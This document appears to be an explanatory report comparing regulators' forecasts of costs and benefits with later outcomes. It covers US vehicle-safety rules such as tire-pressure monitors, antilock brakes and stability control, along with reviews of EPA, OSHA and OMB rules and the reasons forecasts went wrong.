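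An academic study has since tried to measure the deaths avoided by tire-pressure monitors. Carmakers added monitors at different times, and the share of models with them rose from about 3 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2007. This allowed the study to use a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in deaths among models that got monitors with the change over the same period among models that had not yet got them. It used death counts from the federal census of fatal crashes, sales figures from a website, and a sensor-tool company's data on when each model got monitors. It adjusted for sales, for lasting differences between models and between model years, and for each model's own trend. To avoid comparing old cars with new ones, it counted only deaths in a vehicle's first five years.

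Vehicles with monitors had 7.1 fewer deaths per model over those five years. Across 467 models, that is 663 fewer deaths a year, more than five times the department's forecast. Monitors cannot plausibly account for the whole difference. Carmakers often introduced them in redesigned models along with other safety features, and stability control was spreading through new vehicles in the same years.

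The study therefore also looked only at deaths in crashes for which police recorded a tire failure. The reduction there was 0.12 deaths per model, or 56 deaths over five years (about 11 a year). The study found no clear change in deaths that police attributed to wrong tire pressure, but these were so rare (an average of 0.003 per model and model year before monitors) that a change would have been hard to detect. Using the figure of 11 deaths prevented a year, the study concludes that the rule's costs to society exceed its benefits by $752 million to $1,876 million a year, not counting maintenance.

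The figure of 11 is probably too low. The forecast also included crashes in which soft tires made a car skid or take longer to stop, and police would seldom record those as tire failures. The study also mismatches benefits and costs by comparing one year of deaths avoided with the lifetime cost of a whole year's new vehicles. The matching benefit is all the deaths those vehicles prevent over their lifetime, which is 56 in the first five years, or 128 in the study's ten-year version. Both numbers are overstated in one respect, because they treat all the models in the sample as if they had been on sale in the same year.

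Other errors make the monitors look more effective than they were. The same law brought in a stricter tire standard, and the recall of 6.5 million Firestone tires removed many of the worst ones, so some of the drop in tire failures would have happened without monitors. The study's evidence is too weak to show whether the forecast of 119 lives was right, but it does make a net benefit unlikely. Even 128 lives at $8 million each come to about $1 billion, well short of the later cost estimate of $1.8 billion, which includes no maintenance.

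### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes sense when a wheel has stopped turning during hard braking, then release and reapply the brake many times a second. The tires keep rolling, so the driver can still steer. In NHTSA's track tests, whose results Kahane calls impressive, cars almost never spun. On most surfaces, especially wet ones, they also stopped in a shorter distance than when a trained driver worked the pedal with the system switched off. The main exception was gravel, where stopping distances were 28 percent longer.

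In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring antilock brakes on passenger vehicles. When the agency asked for evidence in January 1994, some was available because carmakers were already installing them. General Motors had made them standard on most of its cars by 1992. Early studies by NHTSA and others found fewer collisions with other vehicles on wet roads but more cars running off the road, with no significant net benefit. In July 1996 the agency put off a requirement indefinitely.

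A larger NHTSA evaluation in 2009 mostly confirmed the finding on deaths. It used crashes from 1995 to 2007, including 38,251 fatal cases for cars. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes:

| Change in crashes with antilock brakes | Cars, all crashes | Light trucks, all crashes | Cars, fatal crashes | Light trucks, fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −6%* | −8%* | −1% | +1% |
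| Running off the road | +1% | −11% | +9%* | +6% |
| Hitting pedestrians or cyclists | not given | not given | −13%* | −14%* |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | −17%* | −20%* | −4% | +1% |

One explanation for the extra run-off-road deaths is that drivers felt the pedal vibrate and released it. Safety groups ran a campaign in the mid-1990s telling drivers to keep pressing the pedal, and studies from 2000 to 2002 found that the problem had eased. Some drivers may also have taken more risks because they trusted the brakes. No one has established the cause, but it matters less now because stability control prevents many of the same crashes.

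By waiting for crash data, NHTSA avoided repeating the mistake it had made with the third brake light. A forecast based on the track tests would almost certainly have predicted many lives saved. But the delay probably also allowed some crashes that antilock brakes would have prevented, because the 2009 evaluation found clear reductions in nonfatal crashes that the first studies had been too small to establish. Crashes caused $52 billion of property damage in 1994, and 6 to 8 percent of that is $3 billion to $4 billion. At NHTSA's later estimate of $368 per vehicle, in 2005 dollars, antilock brakes on 15 million vehicles would have cost about $4 billion in 1994 dollars. The brakes may therefore have come close to paying for themselves even without counting prevented injuries, although systems in the mid-1990s were probably more expensive. All new cars and light trucks have had antilock brakes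 since model year 2012 because stability control works through them.

In the table below, the ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a ratio below one means the forecast was too high.

| Device and quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio | Evidence behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third brake light, reduction in rear-end collisions | 33% | 4.3% | 0.13 | Trials on taxis and company cars |
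| Third brake light, damage avoided a year (1994 dollars) | About $666 million | $655 million | 0.98 | The same trials, with cautious assumptions |
| Third brake light, cost per vehicle (1994 dollars) | $6.34–10.37 | $13.60 | 1.3–2.1 | Analysis of prototypes |
| Tire-pressure monitors, net cost a year with full maintenance (2001 dollars) | $1,479 million | $2,813 million | 1.9 | Agency estimates of equipment and sensor prices |
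| Tire-pressure monitors, lives saved a year | 119 | 11 to 663, neither reliable | 0.1–5.6 | Calculation from tire surveys, stopping distances and crash data |
| Antilock brakes, fatal crashes | Large reduction implied, no official figure | 1% fewer for cars, 1% more for light trucks, neither significant | None | Test-track results |

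## Do regulators in other fields make the same errors?

Regulators of pollution and workplace hazards also tend to overestimate the benefits of their rules, as NHTSA did with airbags, and they overestimate total costs more often than they underestimate them. A few agencies and a few kinds of rule account for much of this pattern, and economists dispute whether the cost errors amount to a bias. Reviewers have checked the estimates for fewer than one in ten major American rules.

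### Why total cost and unit cost need separate checks

Most later reviews build on a study by three economists at Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared agencies' cost forecasts with later measurements for 25 rules. Most of the rules came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and seven came from California or abroad. The study counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome was within 25 percent of it or inside its stated range.

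| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but the detailed results show two for total cost and six for unit cost. Unit cost here usually means the cost of removing one unit of pollution, so it is closer to the cost per life saved than to the price of an airbag.

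Harrington and colleagues use an invented example to show why total cost and unit cost need separate checks. A rule requires 100 plants to cut their daily emissions from 100 units to 25, at a forecast cost of $200,000 per plant. The forecast is therefore a cut of 7,500 units for $20 million, or about $2,667 per unit. If the plants were actually emitting only 50 units each, the rule would still cost $20 million but would remove only 2,500 units, at $8,000 each. If there were instead 200 plants, each emitting 50 units and spending $100,000, the forecast would be right about the total cost, too high on cost per plant, and too low on cost per unit, which would be $4,000.

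EPA and OSHA made this kind of error. They overestimated unit costs for six rules and underestimated them for six. They overestimated total costs largely because the rules achieved less than planned. OSHA overestimated the reduction in exposure for five of eight rules and never underestimated it. Industry spent far less on OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard than the agency expected, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Under the workplace lead standard, employers relied on protective gear such as respirators instead of the equipment OSHA had priced, and the air in the plants stayed heavily contaminated for years.

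A forecast that underestimates the unit cost can still overestimate the total cost, because companies that find the equipment too expensive don't install it. When that happens, "society pays less, and it gets less," as Harrington and colleagues put it. Total costs below the forecast can therefore mean that the rule succeeded at low cost or that companies didn't follow it.

### The White House's check of 47 rules

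The White House budget office (OMB) checked forecasts of both benefits and costs in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, which covers 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996 and uses the same 25 percent standard. Forecasts of benefits were too high for 19 rules and too low for only two. Forecasts of costs were too high for 16 and too low for 12. Forecasts of benefits per dollar of cost were too high for 22 rules, accurate for 11 and too low for 14.

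Sorting OMB's results by agency changes the picture:

| Agency | Benefit per dollar too high | Accurate | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| EPA | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| NHTSA | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Department of Energy | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 22 | 11 | 14 |

Excluding OSHA's rules, the forecasts were too pessimistic for 14 rules and too optimistic for 11. OSHA's errors were also large. Later research found no benefit from its rules on electric power generation, logging and scaffolds. Cost estimates were too high more often than too low only because of the Energy Department's efficiency standards for appliances. Without those standards, the estimates were too high for 12 rules and too low for 12.

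OMB suggested that the inflated benefits fit a theory in political economy that organizations produce information favorable to their own plans. That may describe OSHA, but an agency trying to promote its rules would also understate their costs, and Harrington and colleagues found no sign that EPA or OSHA did so systematically.

The counts depend on some debatable choices. Where researchers had measured only the benefits or only the costs, OMB assumed that the forecast of the other was accurate. Dropping those rules leaves 32, of which 15 had overly optimistic forecasts and nine had overly pessimistic ones, so the overall result still holds. OMB also scored the benefit forecasts for 12 of the 13 pesticide rules as accurate because a ban by definition removes the pesticide, but that does not show whether anyone's health improved.

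Reviewers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same rule. After EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb, it let peanut farmers use paraquat, which was cheaper. Harrington and colleagues judged the cost forecast too high, but OMB judged it too low because paraquat may work less well and nobody had estimated any resulting crop losses.

OMB judged NHTSA's record the best of any agency, though NHTSA overestimated benefits for five of its eight rules. Its estimate was accurate for lap-and-shoulder belts in the back seat and too low for stronger side doors on light trucks and reflective tape on heavy trailers, whose benefits were at least twice the forecast. When NHTSA relaxed its bumper standard in 1982, it overestimated both the savings and the extra crash damage by a factor of about two. The ratio of benefit to cost was therefore accurate, but the net gain was $8 per car instead of the predicted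 $15.

OMB, citing the airbag validation study, pointed out that errors of this size don't necessarily change a decision. *An Analysis of the Eighth Government Report on the Costs and Benefits* (Hahn, Litan and Malik 2005), a peer review of OMB's draft, provides a rough check. Of 111 major rules with forecasts of both costs and benefits, 88 passed a cost-benefit test on the agencies' best estimates. With the highest benefits and lowest costs in the agencies' own ranges, 96 passed, and with the lowest benefits and highest costs, 68 did. For about one rule in four, passing therefore depended on where in those ranges the true costs and benefits lay.

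### Newer reviews

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarizes nine case studies that RFF commissioned. They cover 24 rules and provide 34 comparisons of forecast and outcome:

| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The methods are better than those in most earlier work. For example, Randall Lutter tested a rule meant to keep *Salmonella* out of eggs. He compared illness from the strain found in eggs with illness from strains common in poultry but not in eggs, before and after the rule. He could not show that the rule had any effect.

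Morgenstern sees a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but says the sample is too small and varied for statistical conclusions. The tendency on costs is weaker than the ten overestimates suggest, because nine come from two studies. One covers five appliance standards, and its authors credited the standards with all the unexpected progress in appliance technology. The other covers water-treatment loans in four states and inferred costs from towns' loan requests, which may have been strategic. Of the remaining three cost forecasts, one was too high and two were too low.

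Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed a narrower set of 28 peer-reviewed studies covering 13 EPA rules. They could judge the total cost forecast for only three rules. It was probably too high for two and about right for one. For unit cost, they found four probable overestimates and at least two underestimates, often for only some of the affected companies. They drew no conclusion about whether EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low.

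The study's clearest finding is that companies complied differently than EPA expected under 10 of the 13 rules. For instance, EPA expected most car plants to install expensive equipment to clean up paint fumes, but the plants in the study mostly changed the paint. The most common sources of error were a wrong baseline (eight rules) and a failure to allow properly for new technology (six rules).

Reviewers reached different verdicts on cost forecasts for the acid rain program, depending on what they measured. The program began in the 1990s and let power plants trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Harrington and colleagues list it among the rules whose costs the government overestimated, while OMB scored the cost forecast for its first phase as accurate. Fraas and colleagues found that the total cost in the first years was $700 million to $900 million a year, in line with the forecast of $700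 million to $1.5 billion, but that the forecast unit cost was probably too high. Morgenstern lists the second-phase forecast as an underestimate, because it assumed that all generating units would use the cheapest method of compliance and almost a quarter did not.

European reviews give similar results. In a British review of eight rules, the cost forecasts were too high for five and too low for two. In a review of European Union environmental law, the forecasts for four of five directives were at least double the outcome. Dutch forecasts were more accurate. Five of eight were too high, but the total, just over €12 billion, was only 13 percent above the outcome. The European reviewers attributed this to good national statistics. These reviews are not fully independent of the American ones, since Harrington and Morgenstern also worked on the British study. The American samples also overlap,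 since OMB's 47 rules include 15 of the 28 that the RFF team analyzed in the journal version of its study.

### Is there really a bias in cost forecasts?

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys, including several of those above. In every one, cost forecasts were too high more often than too low. Simpson, then an economist at the EPA, argues that this would happen even if the forecasts were right on average.

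He reasons that costs are lopsided, because they rarely fall below zero but can run far above what anyone expected. Suppose nine rules in ten cost $80 million and the tenth costs $280 million. A regulator who always forecasts the average, $100 million, has no bias but is too high nine times out of ten. Total costs are especially prone to this because they are the product of two uncertain numbers, the unit cost and the number of units. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, their product is below its average about 60 percent of the time.

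Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome is misleading too. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the best forecast is 100. That is twice the outcome in one case and two-thirds of it in the other, so the average ratio is 1.33 even though the forecast is unbiased.

Simpson's alternative is to fit a line through forecasts and outcomes. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should start at zero and have a slope of one. He found only 18 rules with usable totals for both, and got:

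Outcome = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast

The standard errors are 0.132 and 0.084, so the two numbers do not differ significantly from zero and one, respectively, and he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), cautions that this result is not strong evidence of no bias, because the data are limited and noisy. The margin of error for the slope runs from about 0.78 to 1.12, so the test could fail to detect that expensive rules cost on average a fifth less than forecast. Eight of the 18 rules are the Dutch ones with unusually good forecasts, and only one is EPA's.

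There are other reasons to think some of the overestimation is real. Harrington and colleagues point out that some environmental laws encourage agencies to estimate the maximum cost instead of the average, which makes those forecasts too high by design. Simpson's argument also requires a few rules that cost far more than forecast, but the only two underestimates of total cost in the RFF sample were for small rules. The lack of large overruns is weak evidence, because if one rule in ten overran badly, a sample of 19 rules would still include none about 13 percent of the time. The renewable fuel standard, which is in Morgenstern's sample, is a likely example of such an overrun. The price of its biofuel credits, an upper limit on its cost, exceeded EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013 and 2014, though it later fell.

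Advocates of regulation often blame industry for inflated cost estimates. Robert Shull of the advocacy group OMB Watch, for example, said that estimates tend to be too high because agencies rely on industry figures, according to Government Executive's *OMB* (2006). Industry forecasts do run high. In a 1997 study cited by Simpson, all 12 were too high and 11 were more than double the actual cost, much like the carmakers' estimates for airbags. But the agencies' forecasts in these reviews are much closer to the actual costs, which suggests that agencies already discount much of what industry tells them.

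Simpson concludes that it would be premature to lower all cost forecasts, and the evidence supports him. In the 18 rules he examined, forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times it. Even if forecasts have a modest average bias, correcting for it would do little to reduce errors that large in individual forecasts.

### Which rules get checked

OMB counted 1,119 major rules it had reviewed since 1981. It said its 47 cases were less than 10 percent of the major rules from the period they covered. It called them a convenience sample, meaning the rules for which someone happened to have published a check, and said it did not know whether this biased the results. No law required agencies to compare their forecasts with outcomes systematically.

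Researchers have tended to choose rules with good data or an interesting feature. Eight of the 25 rules in the first RFF review used market mechanisms such as tradable permits, which were then a tiny fraction of all regulation. Harrington and colleagues attributed this partly to the data that markets produce and partly to economists' fondness for such mechanisms. The agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight, so the sample probably exaggerates how often regulators overestimate costs. Of the 28 studies in the 2021 review, 11 concern the acid rain program, because power plants have to report detailed data. Morgenstern had hoped to avoid the problem by studying whole classes of rules, but the data were not good enough, so he turned to research competitions, which favored original proposals.

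Reviewers also almost never learn what would have happened under rules that governments dropped. OMB describes a partial exception, a rule against repetitive strain and similar injuries that OSHA issued in November 2000. OSHA predicted that the rule would cut these injuries from 647,344 a year to 517,344 after ten years. Congress overturned it four months later, but by 2003 the number had fallen to 435,180. Some of the drop may reflect changes in what employers recorded, but if most of it was real, OSHA had assumed far too little voluntary improvement.

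After-the-fact estimates of both costs and benefits are especially scarce. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, examined the studies behind OMB's figures and a later review of 61 rules, which had reported no bias in benefit-cost ratios. He found only five rules with after-the-fact estimates of both costs and something close to benefits, such as injuries avoided. All five were NHTSA rules, including those on airbags and the third brake light. For many of the others, the benefit was either missing or reported only as a quantity such as acres no longer treated with a pesticide.

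Lutter attributes the difference mainly to data. EPA seldom has a comparison group as good as NHTSA's older cars. The law also forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards, so it has less reason to find out what they were. One of the studies in Morgenstern's review has since estimated both costs and health effects for the acid rain program, but it modeled the health effects instead of counting deaths or illnesses directly.

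## What caused the errors?

The largest errors in the car-safety forecasts came from the estimates of how well a device worked and how many deaths remained for it to prevent. Analysts multiply these two estimates, so their errors multiply too.

In an invented example, analysts expect 10,000 deaths a year in the relevant crashes and think a new device will prevent 30 percent of them, so they forecast 3,000 lives saved. Without the device, only 8,000 people a year would have died, and the device prevents 12 percent of those deaths, saving 960 lives. The forecast is about 3.1 times the actual figure. Overestimating effectiveness contributes a factor of 2.5 (30 ÷ 12) and overestimating the target population a factor of 1.25 (10,000 ÷ 8,000), which multiply to about 3.1.

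Errors in opposite directions cancel. If the analysts had expected only 3,200 deaths, they would have forecast 960 lives saved, which would have looked exactly right even though both inputs were badly wrong. NHTSA's damage forecast for the third brake light was right for much the same reason.

Multiplying the separate effects of input errors gives their exact combined effect only when the inputs don't affect each other. In the 1984 airbag forecast, the errors in effectiveness and belt use together inflated the result by a factor of 3.6, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 4.6.

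### Trials and early buyers

Before a device is mandated, analysts have to judge it from tests or from data on the few people who already own it, and both tend to overstate its benefits. Engineers design a test around the hazard that the device addresses. Antilock brakes and the third brake light both did far better in tests than in everyday use, where their performance depends on drivers' habits.

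Crash records from early buyers have a different flaw, which is that these buyers may not be typical drivers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that married and college-educated drivers in Washington State were more likely than others to have an airbag. They found no sign that young men, people with low incomes or people with driving violations were more likely to have one. Cautious people have fewer serious crashes in any car, so if they buy a device first, a simple comparison overstates its benefit. Hoy (2023) points out that people at higher risk might buy first instead, which would make a device look less effective than it is.

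NHTSA's use of control crashes, which stability control could hardly affect, removes much of this bias:

Effectiveness = 1 − (relevant crashes with the system ÷ without it) ÷ (control crashes with the system ÷ without it)

Suppose a model has 100 single-vehicle crashes and 200 control crashes before it gets the system. Its new buyers are more careful and have 20 percent fewer crashes of both kinds, and the system prevents 35 percent of the remaining single-vehicle crashes. There are then 52 single-vehicle crashes and 160 control crashes. Single-vehicle crashes have fallen by 48 percent, but the formula gives 1 − 0.52 ÷ 0.80, or 35 percent, which is the true effect.

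The correction works only if caution reduces both kinds of crash in the same proportion. Caution probably reduces running off the road more than being hit from behind, so some bias may remain. Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that blameless drivers in police reports are also not a random sample, because attentive drivers avoid many collisions that others would have caused.

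The errors in the stability control estimates were small, even though NHTSA had to rely on a sample of mostly luxury cars. Only the estimate for light trucks later fell, as we would expect from early-buyer bias, and the new figure is just inside the old margin of error.

### Baselines that moved

A forecast of a rule's effects can be wrong because it misjudges what would have happened without the rule. Other laws can shrink the target population, as the 55 mph speed limit and state belt laws did for airbags, and carmakers can install the device voluntarily. Both make the forecast of the rule's benefits too high, and voluntary installation also makes the forecast of its total cost too high. A worsening trend, such as the rise in pedestrian deaths before 2023, makes the forecast of benefits too low.

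A baseline can quickly become outdated, as the one for stability control did. NHTSA based its 71 percent baseline on carmakers' plans from the summer of 2006. On September 13, Ford announced that all its light vehicles would have the system as standard by model year 2010. NHTSA published its proposal five days later and its final analysis the following March. In a footnote to the final analysis, it mentioned Ford's statement and wrote that plans "continue to evolve".

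Congress had already ordered a rule before Ford's announcement, and Ford may have been preparing for it. The announcement therefore doesn't necessarily show that the rule was less necessary than NHTSA thought. Simons explains that carmakers build expected requirements into models they are already redesigning because this is cheaper than changing them later. He therefore refused to count everything installed before a rule's effective date as voluntary. He also considered it hard to judge carmakers' intentions from what they installed.

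The same problem affects an argument against the airbag mandate. Maheshri and Winston cite research from 1995 in which buyers were willing to pay what a driver's airbag cost, and they conclude that the government acted prematurely in requiring airbags in every new car and light truck. If buyers would have bought airbags anyway, the mandate saved few additional lives. By 1995, however, carmakers had been subject to the 1984 rule for years, so the rule was partly responsible for the airbags buyers could choose from.

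### Did drivers take more risks?

People who feel better protected may drive faster or follow the car ahead more closely, which cancels part of the safety gain. Economists call this offsetting behavior. The University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman made the argument famous in 1975 with a study of the first federal safety standards. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the devices those standards required: seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels.

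Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without mandated safety devices. Peltzman instead used past trends in deaths and economic and other variables to estimate the death rate without the standards, and found no difference from the actual rate. In his data the standards saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal crashes, as one would expect if drivers gave up some of the added safety to go faster. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he held most confidently, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In a longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he described the evidence on drivers' behavior more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

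Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should be separate and used poor proxies. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped the proxies, he found, using the same model, that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behavior. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to be much larger than the offset.

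Peltzman has since distanced himself from the estimate, but not from the theory. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He says his critics accept that people respond to regulation in this way but disagree about how much.

Winston and colleagues tried to answer the question with data on individual drivers. In their model, an airbag lowers the risk of injury at any given speed. A driver can then keep the same speed and be safer, drive faster at the old risk, or do some of both, so theory cannot predict the result. They surveyed 1,307 Washington drivers and matched them with state crash records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes. Drivers who buy these devices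 may differ from those who don't, so the researchers jointly estimated who buys them and how the devices affect crashes. They used insurance discounts and earlier ownership of such cars to explain who bought the devices, assuming that neither affects crashes directly.

Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, a benefit the regulators had not intended. If so, a forecast that counts only lives saved overstates the safety benefit and leaves out the time saved.

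The evidence is too thin to conclude that drivers offset the airbag's benefit by taking more risks. Only 16 crashes in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues estimate that the airbag reduced such injuries by roughly 20 percent, with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 69 percent reduction to a 29 percent increase. That range includes the entire forecast in NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis, Amendment to FMVSS No. 208* (1984), which was that airbags alone would prevent 25 to 45 percent of moderate to critical injuries. The data are as compatible with no offsetting as with complete offsetting. Drivers who take more risks should also have more collisions, but the study estimated that airbags slightly reduced collisions, though the effect was not statistically significant. The study's use of earlier airbag ownership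 is also doubtful, because someone who has already bought one car with an airbag is probably a cautious driver.

Some other evidence does suggest offsetting. Winston and colleagues cite a finding that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed other cars more closely, and a 1995 study in which injury claims rose after car models got airbags. Later researchers questioned whether rental cars had distorted the airbag result.

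Offsetting cannot explain why airbags fell so far short of the forecast, because Kahane's comparison of drivers with front passengers largely leaves it out. If the driver went faster because of the airbag, both people were in more danger, and the comparison between them would hardly change. Any offsetting would therefore mean that airbags saved even fewer people than he estimated. By contrast, the measured effect of stability control already includes most offsetting of this kind, because if drivers with the system took bends faster and ran off the road more often, those crashes would count against it.

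Maheshri and Winston think the omission is large. They report that studies based on crash tests or crash records find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states before and after belt laws find a reduction of about 10 percent. As a rough check, they note that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 percent between 2000 and 2023, while highway deaths fell by only about 2 percent.

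That check exaggerates the gap. If belts prevent 45 percent of wearers' deaths, the rise in use should have cut deaths among car occupants by about 14 percent, not 45, because most people already wore one. The 2 percent also includes pedestrians, whose deaths rose by about 3,000 a year between 2010 and 2022. Some discrepancy remains, which may mean the "measured" savings for belts and airbags are too high. Yet Maheshri and Winston also cite their own research on driver-assistance systems, which compares different trim levels of otherwise identical cars, as credible evidence that even basic systems can reduce crashes and deaths.

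### Unit costs that fell with experience

Unit costs usually fall as manufacturers make more of a product, because they find cheaper materials, faster assembly and simpler designs. Simons describes the fall with a learning curve. Its key number is the progress rate, the share of the cost that remains each time cumulative production doubles:

Cost at volume *n₂* = cost at volume *n₁* × (*n₂* ÷ *n₁*)^*b*, where *b* = ln(progress rate) ÷ ln 2

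NHTSA could estimate the rate for five technologies because it had taken each one apart twice, once for the rule and again about five years later. For most other devices, Simons uses an average rate of 0.93, which makes *b* about −0.105. After two doublings, a $100 device costs 100 × 4^−0.105, or 100 × 0.93 × 0.93, which is about $86.

| Technology | Progress rate | Cost of a $100 device after two doublings |
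|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 0.87 | $76 |
| Adjustable head restraints | 0.91 | $83 |
| Driver airbags | 0.93 | $86 |
| Dual brake cylinders | 0.95 | $90 |
| Lap-and-shoulder belts | 0.96 | $92 |

Cumulative output doubles quickly at first and then more slowly. Simons calculates that padding to protect the head cost $16.62 per car in 2001, after 18 million vehicles, and $12.35 in 2019, after 306 million. Cumulative output doubled about four times in those 18 years, after doubling two and a half times in the previous two years.

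An analyst who prices a new device from early examples and ignores learning will therefore overestimate its cost. That could account for all of NHTSA's error on airbags. At a progress rate of 0.93, an overestimate of 15 to 30 percent corresponds to two to four doublings of output. Learning can't account for the carmakers' estimates, which were about three times too high. At that rate, cutting a cost to a third would take 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times the original output.

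The 0.93 figure may also overstate how dependable learning is. Simons left out energy-absorbing steering columns, whose cost rose slightly between the two teardowns, because the technology had changed so much. One type of rear lap belt also became more expensive. Learning cannot explain why tire-pressure monitors and third brake lights cost more than forecast.

### Costs that analysts left out

NHTSA's forecasts and its later measurements mostly cover what a device adds to the price of a new car. Both leave out maintenance and repair, so comparing them cannot reveal the omission. Simons argues that these costs are negligible for most standards. His exceptions are tire-pressure monitors, whose batteries run out, and possibly frontal airbags, although many cars are scrapped rather than repaired after a crash in which an airbag inflates.

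The agency also leaves out some one-time costs. Simons does not count engineering work that results in no new equipment, such as moving a car's controls to meet a standard. In 2007 NHTSA estimated that the strictest timetable it compared for stability control would cost an extra $1 billion over three model years. That estimate excluded the cost of redesigning models and changing assembly lines early, which was the main reason carmakers wanted more time.

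Inconvenience is harder to price. Maheshri and Winston note that about a third of American drivers still did not wear a belt in 1995, when 49 states had belt laws. They infer that many of these people found belts annoying enough to break the law, and that the laws also burdened people who disliked belts but wore them. The inference is reasonable, though some of the drivers without belts may have underestimated their risk. Leaving out burdens like this makes the forecast cost too low.

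### Who gains from a wrong estimate?

NHTSA writes the forecasts for its own rules, and an agency that wants a rule has reason to overstate the benefits and understate the costs. Its record on three rules fits that suspicion only in part, and three are too few to establish a pattern. In 1984 it overestimated the effectiveness of airbags, but also their cost. Its 2007 forecast left out a possible benefit of stability control, and in 2005 the department's own analysis found that tire-pressure monitors cost more than they were worth. Congress had ordered the stability control and tire-pressure rules, so the agency did not need favorable estimates to issue them, but Congress had not ordered the 1984 airbag rule.

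Carmakers have the opposite incentive, and they know more. They thought they could defeat the airbag rule, and the department did repeal an earlier version, so an alarming cost estimate could help them a great deal. They also control information about the baseline, such as their production plans.

To avoid relying on manufacturers' cost figures, the agency mainly uses teardown studies, in which a contractor prices a part without asking its maker. But the agency still has to choose a markup to convert factory cost into a price for the buyer. Older teardown studies used markups from 1.40 to 1.64 before NHTSA settled on 1.51, and the highest gives an estimated price 17 percent above the lowest for the same part. The actual increase in the buyer's price can't be observed. Simons explains that carmakers recover less of their costs on models that face strong competition and more on the others.

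### Were the stated ranges wide enough?

NHTSA usually gave a range with its forecasts. The later estimates fall outside three of these four:

| Forecast | Stated range | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbags, lives saved a year | 4,570–9,110 | 1,590–3,060 |
| Third brake light, cost per vehicle (1994 dollars) | $6.34–10.37 | $13.60 |
| Tire-pressure monitors, net cost a year (2001 dollars) | $791–1,479 million | $1,800–2,813 million |
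| Stability control in every vehicle, lives saved a year | 5,319–9,611 | 7,100–9,600 |

In each case the top of the range was no more than twice the bottom, mainly because the analysts varied one input and held the others fixed. The airbag analysts varied only effectiveness and the tire-pressure analysts varied only sensor replacement, so neither range allowed for errors in belt use or equipment prices.

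For stability control, NHTSA also ran a simulation that varied many inputs at once. It divided crashes into eight groups by whether they involved one vehicle or several, whether they were fatal, and whether the vehicle was a car or a light truck. For each group and each level of injury, it calculated:

Equivalent lives saved = target crashes × effectiveness × injuries per crash × weight of the injury relative to a death × discount factor

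The agency then gave the uncertain inputs probability distributions, based on data where available and otherwise on professional judgment. A computer drew a random value for each input, calculated the costs and benefits, and repeated the process until the average result was stable to within 1 percent. That stability shows that the computer made enough draws, but the average will still be wrong if the distributions are wrong.

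A simpler calculation shows roughly how such a method would change the range. NHTSA had separate effectiveness estimates for cars and light trucks in fatal single-vehicle crashes. Stability control in every vehicle would save about 5,700 lives a year in these crashes if both estimates were at the bottom of their margins of error, and about 9,800 if both were at the top. Both estimates are unlikely to be off by that much in the same direction. Treating the two errors as independent narrows the range to about 6,200 to 9,200, which still includes the 7,100 implied by later measurements.

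The simulation estimated the effect of the rule itself less well. Its formula has no separate term for the share of vehicles that would have had the system without the rule. That share is already built into the number of target crashes and the cost per vehicle. NHTSA's published range for the rule likewise uses a single baseline and does not overlap with the range that 2007 installation rates would give.

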